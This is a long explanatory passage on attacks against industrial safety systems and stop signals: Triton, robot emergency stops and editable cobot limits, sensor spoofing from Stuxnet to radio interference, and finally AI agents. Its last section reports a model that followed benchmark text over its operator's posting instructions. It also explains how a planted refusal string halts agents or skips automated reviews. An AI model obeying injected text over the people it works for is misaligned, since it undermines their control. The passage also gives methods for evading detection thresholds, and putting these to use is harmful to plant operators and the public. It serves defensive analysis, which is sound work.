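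His own company, Dragos, had been more careful in 2017, when it wrote that the malware could lead to deaths, but not easily and probably not directly. To cause an explosion, the attackers would have had to find a hazard that only the SIS prevented, with no relief valve or other physical safeguard. Dragos doubted that anyone could identify such a hazard just by spying on a network.

The evidence most clearly suggests that the attackers were trying to gain control of the plant's safety system without being noticed. It is much less certain that they had also decided to cause an accident. There is similar doubt about the 2016 Industroyer attack near Kyiv, because its tool for disabling a protective relay failed, so no one saw what would have followed.

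### One workstation for control and safety

The attackers could reach both systems because the engineering workstation connected them. Many plants have similar links because a shared network saves wiring and maintenance and lets operators see SIS readings on their normal screens. Engineers often also want to connect from their office computers. But an intruder who takes over an engineer's account may be able to reprogram both the ordinary controls and the safety controllers from the same place.

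Dragos describes several ways to separate them:

- A read-only firewall lets the control system read safety data but blocks attempts to reprogram the SIS. The safety engineering workstation has to be on the protected side, so engineers must go to it in person.
- A data diode, a device that physically lets data travel in only one direction, gives stronger protection for the same purpose.
- A completely separate safety network removes the link, but then the control system can't use the SIS's sensor readings.

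A read-only firewall would probably have blocked the route described in the indictment, since the hackers came through a workstation on the control system's side. Engineers would have to walk to another computer to change safety programs, but this is a modest inconvenience because they change those programs much less often than ordinary controls. The protection would disappear if someone later set up remote access to the safety workstation.

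Phil Neray of the security company CyberX blamed the failure at Petro Rabigh partly on confusion between the office IT staff and the plant's network staff over who had to make sure the protections worked.

### From Iran to a Moscow institute

At first, investigators had reasons to suspect Iran. Iran and Saudi Arabia are rivals, and suspected Iranian hackers had wiped tens of thousands of Saudi Aramco's computers in 2012. A group linked to Iran had also probed Petro Rabigh's networks. David Atch of CyberX attributed Triton to Iran, partly because of time stamps he reconstructed from the code.

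In October 2018, FireEye instead linked the attack to the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics, a state institute in Moscow. Someone using an internet address registered to the institute had looked up public reports on Triton, and FireEye connected much of the hackers' other activity to the same address. A nickname hidden in one of the hackers' tools also appeared on a Russian social media site. FireEye said it had no specific evidence that the institute had written Triton itself. It thought employees could have acted without the institute's knowledge, but found this less plausible.

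The US Treasury imposed sanctions on the institute in 2020. On 24 March 2022, the Justice Department unsealed the indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, a 36-year-old programmer there. A grand jury had charged him in June 2021 with conspiring to damage an energy facility, attempting to damage one, and conspiring to commit computer fraud. The first two charges each carry up to 20 years in prison. CISA's *TTPs of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors Targeting the Energy Sector*, a joint advisory with the FBI and the Department of Energy, describes him as a co-conspirator in deploying Triton.

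The technical evidence for Russian involvement is stronger than any explanation of why Russia would have chosen this target. Relations between Russia and Saudi Arabia were improving in 2017, and King Salman visited Moscow about two months after the August shutdown. Dmitriy Frolovskiy, a Moscow-based analyst, told E&E News he doubted that senior Kremlin officials would have ordered such an attack. Relations between the two countries would matter less if the plant was a testing ground.

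### Later targets

The Justice Department says the conspirators researched similar American refineries between February and July 2018 and tried unsuccessfully to break into the computers of the company that owned them. In April 2019 FireEye reported that the same group had entered a second critical infrastructure facility, where it again targeted the industrial network. SecurityWeek reports that the group has also pursued sites with other kinds of safety systems.

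The FBI warned industry about Triton in *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), issued the day the Justice Department unsealed Gladkikh's indictment. Industrial Cyber's *TRITON malware ‘will likely continue’ threatening ICS systems, global critical infrastructure sector* quotes the FBI as saying that the institute was behind the 2017 attack and was still targeting the energy sector worldwide. The FBI also warned that someone could design a similar attack against other safety systems, according to Industrial Cyber's *Re-emergence of TRITON malware elevates threat levels at critical energy infrastructure installations*. ABB, a competitor of Schneider, had given its own customers that same warning within two weeks of FireEye's first report.

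Adapting Triton to another plant would take considerable work. Much of the malware is publicly available, so a new attacker would not have to decipher the TriStation protocol, but the code that causes harm has to suit each plant. Causing a shutdown requires less knowledge. Attackers also don't always need specialised malware to disable protection. At Polish wind and solar farms in December 2025, intruders who often relied on factory passwords disabled two protective relays.

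### Schneider's changes

Dragos reported in 2017 that newer Triconex controllers were not vulnerable to the attack. Schneider had removed two built-in emergency administrator accounts that a moderately skilled attacker could discover. It had also added digital certificates so the controller and the engineering software could check each other's identity.

CISA considers certificates a stopgap at best. They are stored on the engineering workstation, so an attacker who controls that computer can use them to approve malicious changes. Certificates would have kept out an unknown laptop plugged into the safety network, but they might not have stopped the attackers at Petro Rabigh, who were already on a workstation. Ukraine's grid had the same problem in October 2022, when attackers sent commands through a power company's own control software. Storing the certificate's secret key on a card that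 the engineer removes after each change would at least limit when an intruder could use the key.

For existing controllers, Schneider offered to look for the malware in data that customers collected from their equipment. ICS-CERT's *ICS Advisory (ICSA-18-107-02)* says customers would receive a report on each controller, with instructions for removing anything found. From 1 February 2019, the service required a support contract. Owners of older controllers without a contract could still monitor their networks for Triton's traffic, which several commercial products could detect, but this would reveal hidden code only if an attacker tried to communicate with it.

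## Can a robot's emergency stop be defeated in software?

The attackers at Petro Rabigh could tamper with the plant's safety system because its controllers were programmable. Many robots now make safety decisions in software too. Whether an intruder can defeat a robot's emergency stop depends on what connects the button to the motors. Researchers have also found ways to put people at risk without touching the button, by changing the limits on a robot's movements or the status shown on its screen.

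### From the button to the motors

Pressing a hardwired stop button breaks an electrical circuit, which opens the relays that supply power to the motors. No program is involved, so an intruder on the network has nothing to change. With a software stop, the button sends a signal to a program, which then has to turn the motors off. If someone has altered the program, it may not do so.

*An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*, a 2017 study by Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues, reports that robot makers are gradually moving safety functions from fixed wiring to software because it is more flexible. Some even implement the emergency stop in software. Others, such as Comau, offer a wireless teach pendant, the handheld panel that operators use to program and move a robot. The study warns that an attacker who interferes with such a system could stop the robot at will or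 block a genuine stop, as with a crane's radio remote, though it did not test this.

The robot that Quarta and colleagues tested, a six-joint ABB arm, has two wired emergency stop buttons, one on the pendant and one on the controller cabinet. Both connect to a safety board that is made mostly of relays and simple circuits and that users cannot reprogram. The board sends the robot's state to the main computer but can block the robot without relying on that computer. An intruder who takes over the main computer should therefore be unable to disable the buttons, and Quarta and colleagues report no attack that disabled them.

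### Five attacks on an ABB arm

The team began with a connection to the robot's network but no password. They got in through login details built into the controller's software and programming errors in its network services. They then switched off the login system and loaded their own software, which the robot accepted because it did not check for a digital signature. This gave them control of the main computer and the pendant.

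Such a connection is sometimes easy to find. In a two-week search, the team found 28 robots from five makers that were reachable from the internet. Many more may be reachable through the industrial routers that manufacturers use for remote maintenance. One search found 1,044 routers from a single supplier, eWON, and the team found a way around the login on the eWON device they examined.

Quarta and colleagues describe five kinds of attack on a robot. Their evidence is uneven because they were not allowed to run tests that might break the equipment, which had cost about $75,000.

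| What the attacker changes | What the team showed |
|---|---|
| Control settings | They halved the strength with which one joint corrects its position, and the arm left its path by up to 2 mm |
| Calibration | They prepared false data but did not start the robot; a technician confirmed that it would cause damage |
| The robot's program | They loaded their own code onto the controller |
| The displayed state | The pendant showed "motors off" and "manual" when neither was true |
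| The actual state | They found signs in the software of another ABB robot, YuMi, that an intruder could switch its mode, but had no YuMi to test |

An error of 2 millimetres can ruin a part or weaken a weld in a car body, but it is too small for an operator to notice, so nobody presses the stop button.

If a robot's controller supervises speed and position, changing the calibration can trigger a stop, because the controller detects the unexpected movement. An attacker could repeat the change to keep the robot stopped, much as a repeated stop command can immobilise a crane. However, the supervision gives little protection against someone who controls the main computer. The team examined its code and concluded that an intruder could bypass the checks.

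### When the screen shows "motors off"

In automatic mode, a robot runs stored programs without supervision. In manual mode, the operator moves it with the pendant, often at reduced speed, and has to hold down a "dead-man" switch that stops the robot when released. A technician who sees "manual" and "motors off" on the pendant has good reason to think the robot is safe to approach.

Researchers changed the text on an ABB pendant so that it showed a false status while the robot was in automatic mode with its motors on. An attacker could then start a program with someone beside the arm. The emergency stop would still work, but the person would have no reason to press it until the arm moved. An arm 50 centimetres away, moving at 1 metre per second, would reach them in half a second, probably before they could find the button.

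The danger depends on the robot's other protection. The ABB arm must operate in a cage. If the cage door has a wired switch that stops the robot in automatic mode, opening the door should stop it whatever the screen shows. The Robot Report lists such switches among the safeguards for larger robots, along with light curtains and laser scanners.

YuMi is designed to work beside people without a cage or door. Its operators switch between manual and automatic mode on the pendant's screen instead of with a physical key, as on the tested arm. If the team's reading of the software is right, an intruder could change both the real mode and the displayed one while someone relying on manual mode was working next to the arms.

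Quarta and colleagues recommend a switch wired to the controller, which the operator would have to use before any critical change of state, so that the pendant's software could not confirm the change on the operator's behalf. A workplace can also reduce the risk without new equipment by having staff press a hardwired emergency stop before they enter the robot's work area, so they do not have to rely on the screen.

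### Limits that an attacker can edit

Robots that work beside people, often called cobots, need to be safe without anyone pressing an emergency stop. They limit their own speed, force and momentum, and stay on one side of virtual walls called safety planes. These limits are safety functions, but the robot stores them as settings because the right values depend on the job. For example, an arm that packs soft toys can safely move faster than one that carries a blade.

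In a survey by Quarta and colleagues, 60 percent of respondents said they had needed to customise their robots' safety measures. Only 20 people replied, so the figure is a rough guide at best.

In 2017 the security company IOActive described how an attacker on the network could change the safety settings of three cobots from Universal Robots. The attacker could combine six flaws to take over the robot's computer, replace the file that held the safety limits, and restart the robot so that the new limits took effect. The attacker could then move the arm at will.

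The companies that install these robots often write the settings file's checksum on the equipment so that staff can see whether anyone has changed the file. This reveals accidental or careless changes, but IOActive made an altered file that produced the same checksum.

If an attacker raises a robot arm's speed limit from 0.25 to 1 metre per second, the arm can strike with 16 times the energy, because energy rises with the square of speed. IOActive cites a Canadian university laboratory's finding that even one of the smaller models, moving slowly, has more than enough force to fracture a skull.

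It is less clear whether the attack disabled the robot's built-in stop button. IOActive says the attack disabled "emergency buttons", but it ran the demonstration on the maker's simulator, using the robot's real control program. The replaced file also controls the safety inputs, to which an installer can connect extra buttons and sensors. IOActive says triggering one of these inputs puts the robot into a slower "reduced" mode. The claim probably refers to these inputs, since IOActive reports no separate test of the built-in button.

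Owners of these robots still can't assume that the safety circuit consists only of wires and relays. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) reports a teardown of the controller of a UR3, the smallest of the three models, which found that a programmable chip ran the safety logic. The paper describes the chip as unsuitable for safety-critical use. The teardown does not show that an intruder could reach the chip over the network.

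*Cybersecurity in Robotics* (2021) reports a more direct attack on a mobile robot that carries goods in factories. The robot's laser scanners look for obstacles, and a safety controller cuts the power to the motors when something is too close. The robot had its own Wi-Fi network with a default password, and anyone who joined it could reach the safety controller and replace its program. With the program replaced, the robot still detected obstacles but did not stop for them. An emergency stop button wired straight to the motor supply would still work after such an attack, but the new program could ignore a button wired through the safety controller.

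Evidence also suggests that independent limits help. A flaw in ROS-Industrial, an open-source project whose software controls robots from many manufacturers, let an attacker manipulate a robot's movements. Trend Micro's *Unveiling the Hidden Risks of Industrial Automation Programming* says that an attacker would struggle to cause damaging movements if the safety system was correctly configured, although small unintended movements and interruptions remained possible. In a test without a correct configuration, the tool at the end of the arm fell off. This protection depends on preventing an attacker who controls the movement software from changing the safety settings, which in IOActive's attack were in a file on a computer the attacker already controlled.

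### How the makers replied

*Rogue Robots*, Trend Micro's report on the same research, says ABB welcomed the findings and quickly began planning changes to its products. ABB patched or mitigated all the flaws, and eWON fixed its router. But ABB defended one weakness, the easily recovered passwords in the robot's login system, as intentional. It said the system was meant more to prevent mistakes by workers than to keep out attackers. Passcodes on crane remotes serve the same purpose.

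Universal Robots was slower to patch the flaws. IOActive had reported them in January 2017, but wrote when it published the attack that they were still unpatched. The company said that it knew of the report and that its products "undergo rigorous safety certification" (Engadget, 2017), but such certification mainly covers accidental failures. In a later advisory, CISA rated one of the flaws 9.8 out of 10 for severity and passed on precautions from the maker. These included letting only trusted people near the control box and pendant, which does not stop an attack over the network.

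Rethink Robotics, another cobot maker, appeared to fix its major problems within about a month, Drives & Controls reports.

As with crane remotes, fixes may take years to reach robots already in use, because factories often put off updates for fear of downtime or new faults.

### What ISO 10218 now requires

Quarta and colleagues found in 2017 that none of the safety standards for industrial robots explicitly considered attackers. The third edition of the main standard, ISO 10218-1 (*Robotics — Safety requirements*), published in February 2025, adds cybersecurity requirements as far as they concern robot safety. A contributor to the revision wrote in ELE Times that manufacturers have to carry out a cybersecurity risk assessment. For details, the standard refers to a technical specification that in turn refers to IEC 62443. The contributor would have preferred more emphasis on complying with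 IEC 62443 itself.

The new edition also requires more than 20 safety functions, compared with only a few in the 2011 edition, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. One of them is relevant to the false-display attack. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview with two product specialists about the draft, explains that the larger robots, Class II in the standard, need safe monitoring of their speed in reduced-speed manual mode. If that monitoring runs separately from the main computer, an intruder in the main computer cannot simply speed up the arm while the robot remains in manual mode. The monitoring would not help if the robot was actually in automatic mode.

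Mode selectors can still be software. ANSI, the American standards institute, says that the selector should lock in each position, for instance with a key, but that other means, such as access codes, may replace the selector. Malware on the pendant might bypass or record such a code.

For wireless pendants, ISO's robot standard refers to the 2017 edition of IEC 62745, the standard for cableless control. Only that edition applies, even if IEC publishes a newer one, so robot makers will not automatically have to follow the cybersecurity clause in the draft of the next edition. They still have to meet the robot standard's own cybersecurity requirements.

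The Robot Report says that robots of both classes need hardwired emergency stop buttons. According to IBF Solutions, the companion standard for complete robot installations gives the emergency stop a default rating of SIL 1 and the protective stop, which a device such as a laser scanner triggers automatically, a higher default of SIL 2. The lower rating makes sense for accidental failures, because the button is only a backup. Against an intruder, though, the emergency stop may be the more secure of the two, since a SIL 1 button wired to a relay offers less to attack than a SIL 2 scanner connected to a programmable controller.

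The standard does not cover robots made before it was published, household robots, or service robots in places open to the public. These can be dangerous too. IOActive also hacked UBTech's Alpha 2, a small consumer robot, and made it stab a tomato with a screwdriver.

### What lies between the button and the power?

Anyone responsible for a machine can check its stop by following the signal from the button to the part that cuts the power and listing every piece of software on the way. On the tested ABB arm, the path runs through a wire, a board made mostly of relays, and the switch that powers the motors, with no program that a user can change. A wireless pendant may add its own software, the radio receiver's software and a safety controller's program. Each item on the list raises three questions:

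- Who can change it, and through which connections?
- Would anyone notice a change before the next emergency?
- Do the motors lose power if it stops working?

The same list is worth making for automatic stops, starting at the sensor, and for the screen that tells people whether they may approach. On the mobile robot, the list would have included a safety controller that anyone with the default Wi-Fi password could reprogram. If the manufacturer cannot say what is on the path, the owner should assume that an intruder could disable the stop. Where cutting the power is safe, the owner can add a separate switch in the supply to the motors.

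## Can false sensor readings trigger or prevent a safety trip?

An automatic stop depends on accurate sensor readings. If a false reading looks normal, the safety system sends no stop command, and if it looks dangerous, the system sends a genuine one. Authenticating the command doesn't prevent either failure.

### Stuxnet's recorded values

Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, is the best-known case of normal readings hiding a dangerous condition. Langner (2013) explains in *To Kill a Centrifuge* that Stuxnet contained two different attacks and that only the earlier one, found in a sample from 2007, used recorded values. That attack targeted the plant's Cascade Protection System.

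Natanz enriched uranium gas in groups of 164 connected centrifuges, called cascades. The centrifuges broke often, so the protection system used valves to isolate any that vibrated too much while the others kept running. If isolating centrifuges raised the gas pressure in their part of the cascade, an exhaust valve opened until the pressure returned to normal.

Stuxnet 0.5 sat in the controller between the incoming signals and the legitimate program. It recorded 21 seconds of sensor values and fed them to the program in a loop, so the operators' screens and the software alarms showed normal operation. Meanwhile, it closed valves so that gas could enter the centrifuge cascade but not leave. *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5*, by the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group on nuclear proliferation, reports that the malware closed 330 valves on 110 centrifuges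 and left the valves on the other 54 open. One condition for ending the attack was that the pressure near the gas inlet reached five times its normal value.

The recording alone could not keep the exhaust valves closed, because separate pressure controllers operated them. Langner thinks, with some uncertainty, that the malware changed the calibration of the pressure sensors, so that any pressure registered as normal and these controllers never opened the valves. Sensors at the cascade's inlet and outlets needed the same change, because their readings would otherwise have shut off the gas supply and raised an alarm. The attackers could use one method for all of them because the plant used the same products throughout.

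Nobody has established how much damage this did. Langner believes the attackers wanted to wear out the centrifuges gradually, since destroying hundreds at once would have exposed the attack. The later version, discovered in 2010, changed the centrifuges' speed. Contrary to many accounts, it did not replay recordings. It suspended the legitimate program for up to an hour, so a screen that took its speeds from the controller would have kept showing the last values from before the attack.

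Authenticated sensor readings would not have prevented the deception, because the malware replaced the values after they had reached the controller.

### A reactor with a false low pressure

In *Attacks Against Process Control Systems* (2011), Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues tested what an attacker could achieve with a single sensor. They simulated a chemical reactor that normally runs at 2,700 kilopascals (kPa), about 27 times atmospheric pressure, and becomes unsafe above 3,000 kPa.

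A false pressure reading, set to the sensor's minimum, made the control system try to raise the pressure by closing a valve that normally releases gas. The real pressure passed 3,000 kPa after about 20 hours. False readings from the other two sensors tested, which measured the production rate and the share of one chemical in the released gas, never made the reactor unsafe. Blocking sensor data was also ineffective. The controller kept using the last value it had received, and in 20 trials of a 20-hour blockage the pressure stayed below 2,900 kPa.

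The false reading would also prevent a trip if the safety system shared the compromised sensor, but a safety system with its own pressure sensor would still shut the reactor down at the limit.

To detect such attacks, Cárdenas and colleagues used a mathematical model of the reactor that predicts each reading. Their method, a cumulative sum, adds up the differences between reported and predicted values:

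new total = max(0, old total + |reported − predicted| − *b*)

The allowance *b* covers the model's ordinary errors, and an alarm sounds when the total exceeds a threshold, τ. For the pressure sensor, *b* = 4.1 and τ = 10,000. A reading that stays 4 kPa off therefore never raises an alarm. One that stays 104.1 kPa off adds 100 to the total at each step and raises an alarm after about 100 steps.

In one test, the attacker halved the pressure reading, and without detection the reactor became unsafe after about 13 hours. When detection was on, the alarm came after about 40 minutes and the controller switched to the model's estimate, which kept the pressure safe. The researchers then ran 1,000 simulations of 40 hours each without an attack and got no false alarms. When they cut the thresholds to a tenth, false alarms occurred, but the switch to estimated values never raised the pressure above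 2,794 kPa. They still recommend the switch only until a person investigates.

An attacker who knows the model, *b* and τ can stay below the threshold. The largest constant error that stays hidden for *n* steps is τ ÷ *n* + *b*, which is 104.1 kPa for 100 steps and 5.1 kPa for 10,000. Cárdenas and colleagues also tried a sudden large error that shrank to stay hidden, and a small error that grew towards the end. The growing error worked best, but none of these attacks made the reactor unsafe within the 20 hours tested.

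This result is due in large part to the reactor, which responds slowly, behaves predictably and was designed to cope with many faults. Cárdenas and colleagues warn that other large plants may be less resilient. A detector that needs 40 minutes would be useless on a metal press, where a false reading can injure someone in a fraction of a second.

### False data that agrees with itself

Power grids have many more meters than they need, so a control centre can check the readings against each other. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) proved in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* that an attacker who changes the readings from the right combination of meters can pass this check.

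In a simplified example, two power lines supply a town. One meter shows 30 megawatts on line A, another shows 20 on line B, and a third shows a total of 50. If an attacker changes the first reading to 40, the figures no longer add up, so the control centre can detect an error, but with only three meters it can't tell which reading is false. If the attacker also changes the total to 60, the figures agree, and the control centre overestimates the town's supply by 10 megawatts.

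The control centre estimates the state of the grid, *x*, from a list of meter readings, *z*. A table of numbers, *H*, describes what each meter should show for any given state. The control centre finds the estimate *x̂* that best fits the readings and calculates the residual, *z* − *Hx̂*, which is the difference between the actual readings and those expected from the estimate. A large residual indicates a faulty meter.

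Now the attacker picks any false change in the state, *c*, and adds *a* = *Hc* to the readings. The best estimate becomes *x̂* + *c*, and the residual is

(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

This is the same as before the attack. A stricter threshold would not help, because it would reject genuine readings as often as false ones.

Liu and colleagues looked for such attacks on five standard test grids. In every grid, including the largest, which had 1,122 meters, an attacker could introduce some undetectable error by changing four carefully chosen meters. In the largest grid, an attacker needed at most 27 meters to give one chosen quantity a false value, and between 55 and 140 to do so for ten. An attacker who could only reach a random selection of meters would need roughly 30 to 70 percent of the grid's meters for a reasonable chance of success.

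The attacker also has to know *H*, which depends on the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. Power companies usually keep this secret, though Liu and colleagues note that a commercial map shows much of the North American grid. Their proof applies to a simplified, linear model of power flow that engineers use because the full equations can take too long to solve.

Such an attack would not directly trip a circuit breaker or prevent a trip, because protective relays act on their own local measurements. But it could mislead operators into disconnecting a healthy line or leaving an overloaded one in service.

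With *m* meters and *n* unknown quantities, an attacker who controls any *m* − *n* + 1 meters can always find an undetectable error. In the town, any two of the three meters are enough. To rule out these attacks, a company therefore has to secure at least *n* meters whose readings alone determine all *n* quantities. In the largest test grid, that is at least 299 of the 1,122 meters.

### Changing a reading from across the room

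An attacker may be able to falsify a temperature reading with radio signals, without access to a network or a meter. Many temperature sensors produce a tiny voltage that an amplifier strengthens before a computer reads it. The sensor's wires can act as an antenna, and certain radio signals make the amplifier add a steady voltage, which the computer reads as a higher or lower temperature.

In *Trick or Heat?* (2019), Tu, Rodriguez and colleagues used this effect on laboratory equipment, 3D printers and an incubator for newborns. A low-power transmitter caused the following errors.

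| Device | Distance | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Infant incubator | 1.9 m | Heated to 38.5 °C |
| Infant incubator | 1 m | Cooled to 29 °C |
| Unshielded thermocouple | 3 m | Reading about 56 °C too low |
| Consumer temperature controller | 2 m | Reading up to 32.9 °C too high |

The incubator sounded no alarm. One alarm was set to sound if the baby's skin temperature differed from the chosen setting by more than 1 °C. An attacker could keep the difference within that limit by increasing the interference slowly, which gave the heater time to correct each small false drop. A second alarm, with its own sensor, reacted only above 38.5 °C, and there was no alarm for a cold cabin. Heating took less than 10 minutes, and cooling below 32 °C took about 30 minutes. Nurses usually check a baby's temperature every four hours, or every 30 to 60 minutes if the temperature is unstable.

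Interference can also cause false stops. At one setting, a 3D printer reported that its heated nozzle was disconnected, and at another it showed a temperature 10 °C too high and gave no warning.

Later work covers more targets and methods. *SoK* (2025), a review of physical attacks on sensors, divides the attack signals into "out-of-range" signals, such as sound too high for people to hear, and "cross-field" signals, such as radio waves that affect a thermometer. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) lists studies of electromagnetic attacks on drones, medical implants and power systems. *PowerRadio* (2024) describes how to alter readings through a power supply's ground wire, so the attacker does not have to aim at the sensor.

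Some claims about range need caution. *Environmental Rate Manipulation Attacks on Power Grid Security* (2025) credits the 2019 experiments with demonstrating attacks at up to 16 metres. Tu and colleagues estimated their longest distances because their room was too small to measure them, and those distances are for a reading error of only half a degree.

*Hierarchical Sensor-Spoofing Defence Framework for Networked DC Microgrids via Cyber-Physical Coordination* (2026) combines the physical attack with the idea behind *a* = *Hc*. The attacker disturbs voltage and current sensors together so that the errors imitate the normal behaviour of a small power grid. This would defeat a check based on a model of the grid, but the paper assumes that the attacker can coordinate the two errors precisely enough to do this.

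### How many sensors does an attacker have to deceive?

When *k* of *n* sensors must agree before a plant trips, an attacker needs *k* false high readings to cause a trip. Preventing a trip takes *n* − *k* + 1 false normal readings, which leave fewer than *k* sensors showing the danger. If two of three sensors must agree, for example, two false normal readings leave only one sensor showing the danger, and the plant keeps running.

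The two numbers always add up to *n* + 1. With a fixed number of sensors, making false trips harder to cause therefore makes real trips easier to prevent.

| Rule | False readings to cause a trip | False readings to prevent a trip | If two sensors share a weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 1 | 2 | One attack can do either |
| 2 of 2 | 2 | 1 | One attack can do either |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | One attack can do either |

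The last column matters most in practice. The formula counts sensors that an attacker has to deceive separately, so two sensors with the same weakness count as one. In a 2-of-3 system, an attacker who deceives any such pair controls the vote, even if the third sensor is independent.

Suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance of deceiving each of three independent sensors. The chance of deceiving at least two is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8 percent. If the same trick deceives either all three or none, the chance is 10 percent, the same as with one sensor. Engineers already allow for common-cause failures, but they base the allowance on accidental faults.

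Sensors on the same cable or power supply may pick up the same interference, and so may sensors in different places. Tu and colleagues tested a metal chamber with two temperature sensors, one of them behind an inner metal panel. Radio waves aimed through the chamber's window shifted both readings in a similar way, so comparing them would not have revealed the attack.

A plant that buys three identical sensors from one batch also risks having the same tampering in all three. *SenTrojan* (2026) describes malicious changes to a sensor's hardware that falsify its output when a certain signal or physical effect triggers them, and reports reliable triggering in tests on 14 sensors. In *Silent Subversion* (2026), a component planted in a satellite's supply chain silences a genuine sensor and sends false values in the correct format.

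The third is a shared configuration tool. Technicians commonly use one computer to set the range and calibration of every sensor. Malware on that computer could change all of these settings so that a dangerous pressure appeared normal, much as Stuxnet apparently did from a controller. The plant would have to restrict changes to the settings to keep the three votes separate, for example with a physical switch on each sensor that blocks changes.

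### Different sensors and plausibility checks

Sensors that work on different physical principles are harder to deceive together. In a vessel of boiling liquid, pressure and temperature rise together, so an attacker who hides a rise in pressure also has to forge a matching temperature. Using two kinds of thermometer offers less certain protection. Tu and colleagues could not use radio signals to produce a stable error in metal resistance sensors connected to one amplifier board. But they raised the reading of a consumer temperature controller that also uses a metal resistance sensor by up to 32.9 °C, so the result probably depends on the electronics and wiring as well.

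Different sensors also disagree more often when nothing is wrong, because they react at different speeds and drift in different ways. Suppose two pressure gauges normally differ by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 kPa, and a computer compares them once a minute. If it raises an alarm at a difference of 30 kPa, it will produce about four false alarms a day. At 50 kPa, it will produce about one every three years, but an attacker can hide an error of nearly 50 kPa. The higher threshold would be worth using in the simulated reactor, which normally runs 300 kPa below its limit. An incubator has much less room for hidden errors, because only two degrees separate a healthy temperature from a harmful one.

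A receiver can also detect radio interference directly. Tu and colleagues built a simple one that covers the frequency range that affects the sensor, and it detected their transmitter from 3 metres away. This method doesn't require predicting the temperature, but it detects only the kind of interference its designers expected. Shielding and filters also help, although the incubator's metal shielding had openings for its control panel and air supply.

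A warning that a reading is false does not show what the true value is. If the plant trips on every warning, anyone who can disturb a sensor can stop it at will. If it instead continues on a model's estimate, an attacker who has also falsified that estimate can keep it running as conditions become dangerous. For a process that is safe when stopped, tripping is usually the better choice when the remaining sensors cannot establish the true value. But a slow process such as the reactor can reasonably run on an estimate for an hour while someone reads a gauge on the vessel.

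### Backups that need no signal

Like relief valves, some other safeguards work without a sensor reading. Bursting discs are thin metal plates that break at a set pressure. Some steam turbines have a bolt that a spring holds in place until excessive speed throws it outwards and trips the turbine. A thermal fuse melts and cuts the power to a heater.

The exhaust valves at Natanz also relieved pressure, but they opened only when an electronic controller received a high reading. An ordinary relief valve venting to the open air would have stayed shut, because even a dangerous pressure inside the centrifuges would have been lower than the pressure outside. The centrifuges ran in a near vacuum, and the gas turns solid at room temperature at about a tenth of atmospheric pressure. The plant would have needed a mechanical valve that opened into an evacuated tank and reacted to very small changes in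 pressure.

Precision is also a problem in an incubator. A thermal fuse could prevent extreme overheating, but it would have to allow normal temperatures and might not react reliably at 38.5 °C. It also couldn't protect a baby from cold, since cutting off the heater would make the incubator colder.

Mechanical devices can also activate when they shouldn't. A relief valve may leak or open early if the plant runs too close to the valve's set pressure. The simulated reactor is cheapest to run near 3,000 kPa, because less raw material escapes with the released gas, so running it at a lower pressure to leave a margin for a relief valve raises daily operating costs.

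## Which of these attacks could reach a stop signal sent to an AI system?

All five kinds of attack on industrial stop signals have a counterpart for AI agents, although few real cases are on record. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by browsing websites, editing files or sending messages. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls this software a harness and explains that it determines which actions the agent can take.

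### Six ways to stop an agent

The simplest stop signal is a written instruction. When the user types "stop", the model receives the word in the same stream of text as its task, the conversation so far and the contents of any page or file it has opened, and it may follow the wrong part of that text. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes a test in which staff told a model to post its results only to an internal chat service. The public benchmark it was working on included instructions to post results on the website GitHub, and the model followed those instead. A model could ignore an order to stop in the same way, by following other text.

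The other routes bypass the text. A user can cancel the task, which signals the harness to stop giving the model work. An administrator can kill the process (the running program) or revoke the key, a secret string that a program presents to use a model or another online service. Closing the account disables all its keys. Someone can also switch off the machine.

| Route | Travels in the agent's text stream? | What may continue afterwards |
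|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | Yes | Everything, if the model ignores it |
| Cancelled task | No | Actions that the harness has already started |
| Killed process | No | Other copies, or a new one that starts automatically |
| Revoked key | No | Work that uses other keys or a stored approval |
| Closed account | No | Work under other accounts |
| Machine switched off | No | Work on other machines |

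### The string that halted Claude

The closest parallel to Poland's radio-stop is a fixed string of characters that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published for software developers. Claude refused to continue when it read the string. Developers used it to check that their programs could handle a refusal, including one that arrives halfway through an answer with no explanation. Like the Polish tones, the string carried no proof of who had sent it.

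Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, lists places where an attacker could plant the magic string, such as web forms, company documents, error logs and shared chats. One copy could halt an agent until someone deleted the string, because a harness commonly resends the saved conversation to the model with each new request. Unlike an attacker who wants to keep a crane halted, this attacker did not have to keep transmitting.

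*Blocking Claude*, by aphyr, describes planting the string in web pages to keep Claude from reading them. The string worked only in one kind of page element, and Claude often read a stored copy of a page instead of fetching the current one, so it could miss a newly planted string.

clawtom (2026), in *The Refusal String Attack*, an unverified account on a personal blog, describes a scheduled agent that kept stopping without an error message. From outside, this looked the same as a timeout or a programming mistake. The logs did show violations of Anthropic's usage policy, which suggested that the agent was doing something wrong. Its operators therefore removed a task involving Wikipedia, which didn't help and complicated the next twelve hours of their search. Crane owners who replace a healthy receiver after an attack make a similar mistake.

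A false stop can also let something dangerous through. Olejnik gives the example of an automated review in which a model checks a design document or a program's source code. If the material contains the string, the review ends before the checks run. The attacker has then disabled the check if the company lets material proceed unless the model reports a problem, but achieves only a delay if the company requires a positive result. Frichette also refers to malware that used the string, presumably to halt AI tools that analysts use to examine such programs.

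Anthropic had changed this behaviour by May 2026, according to Frichette, and the string no longer works.

### A stop text for hostile agents

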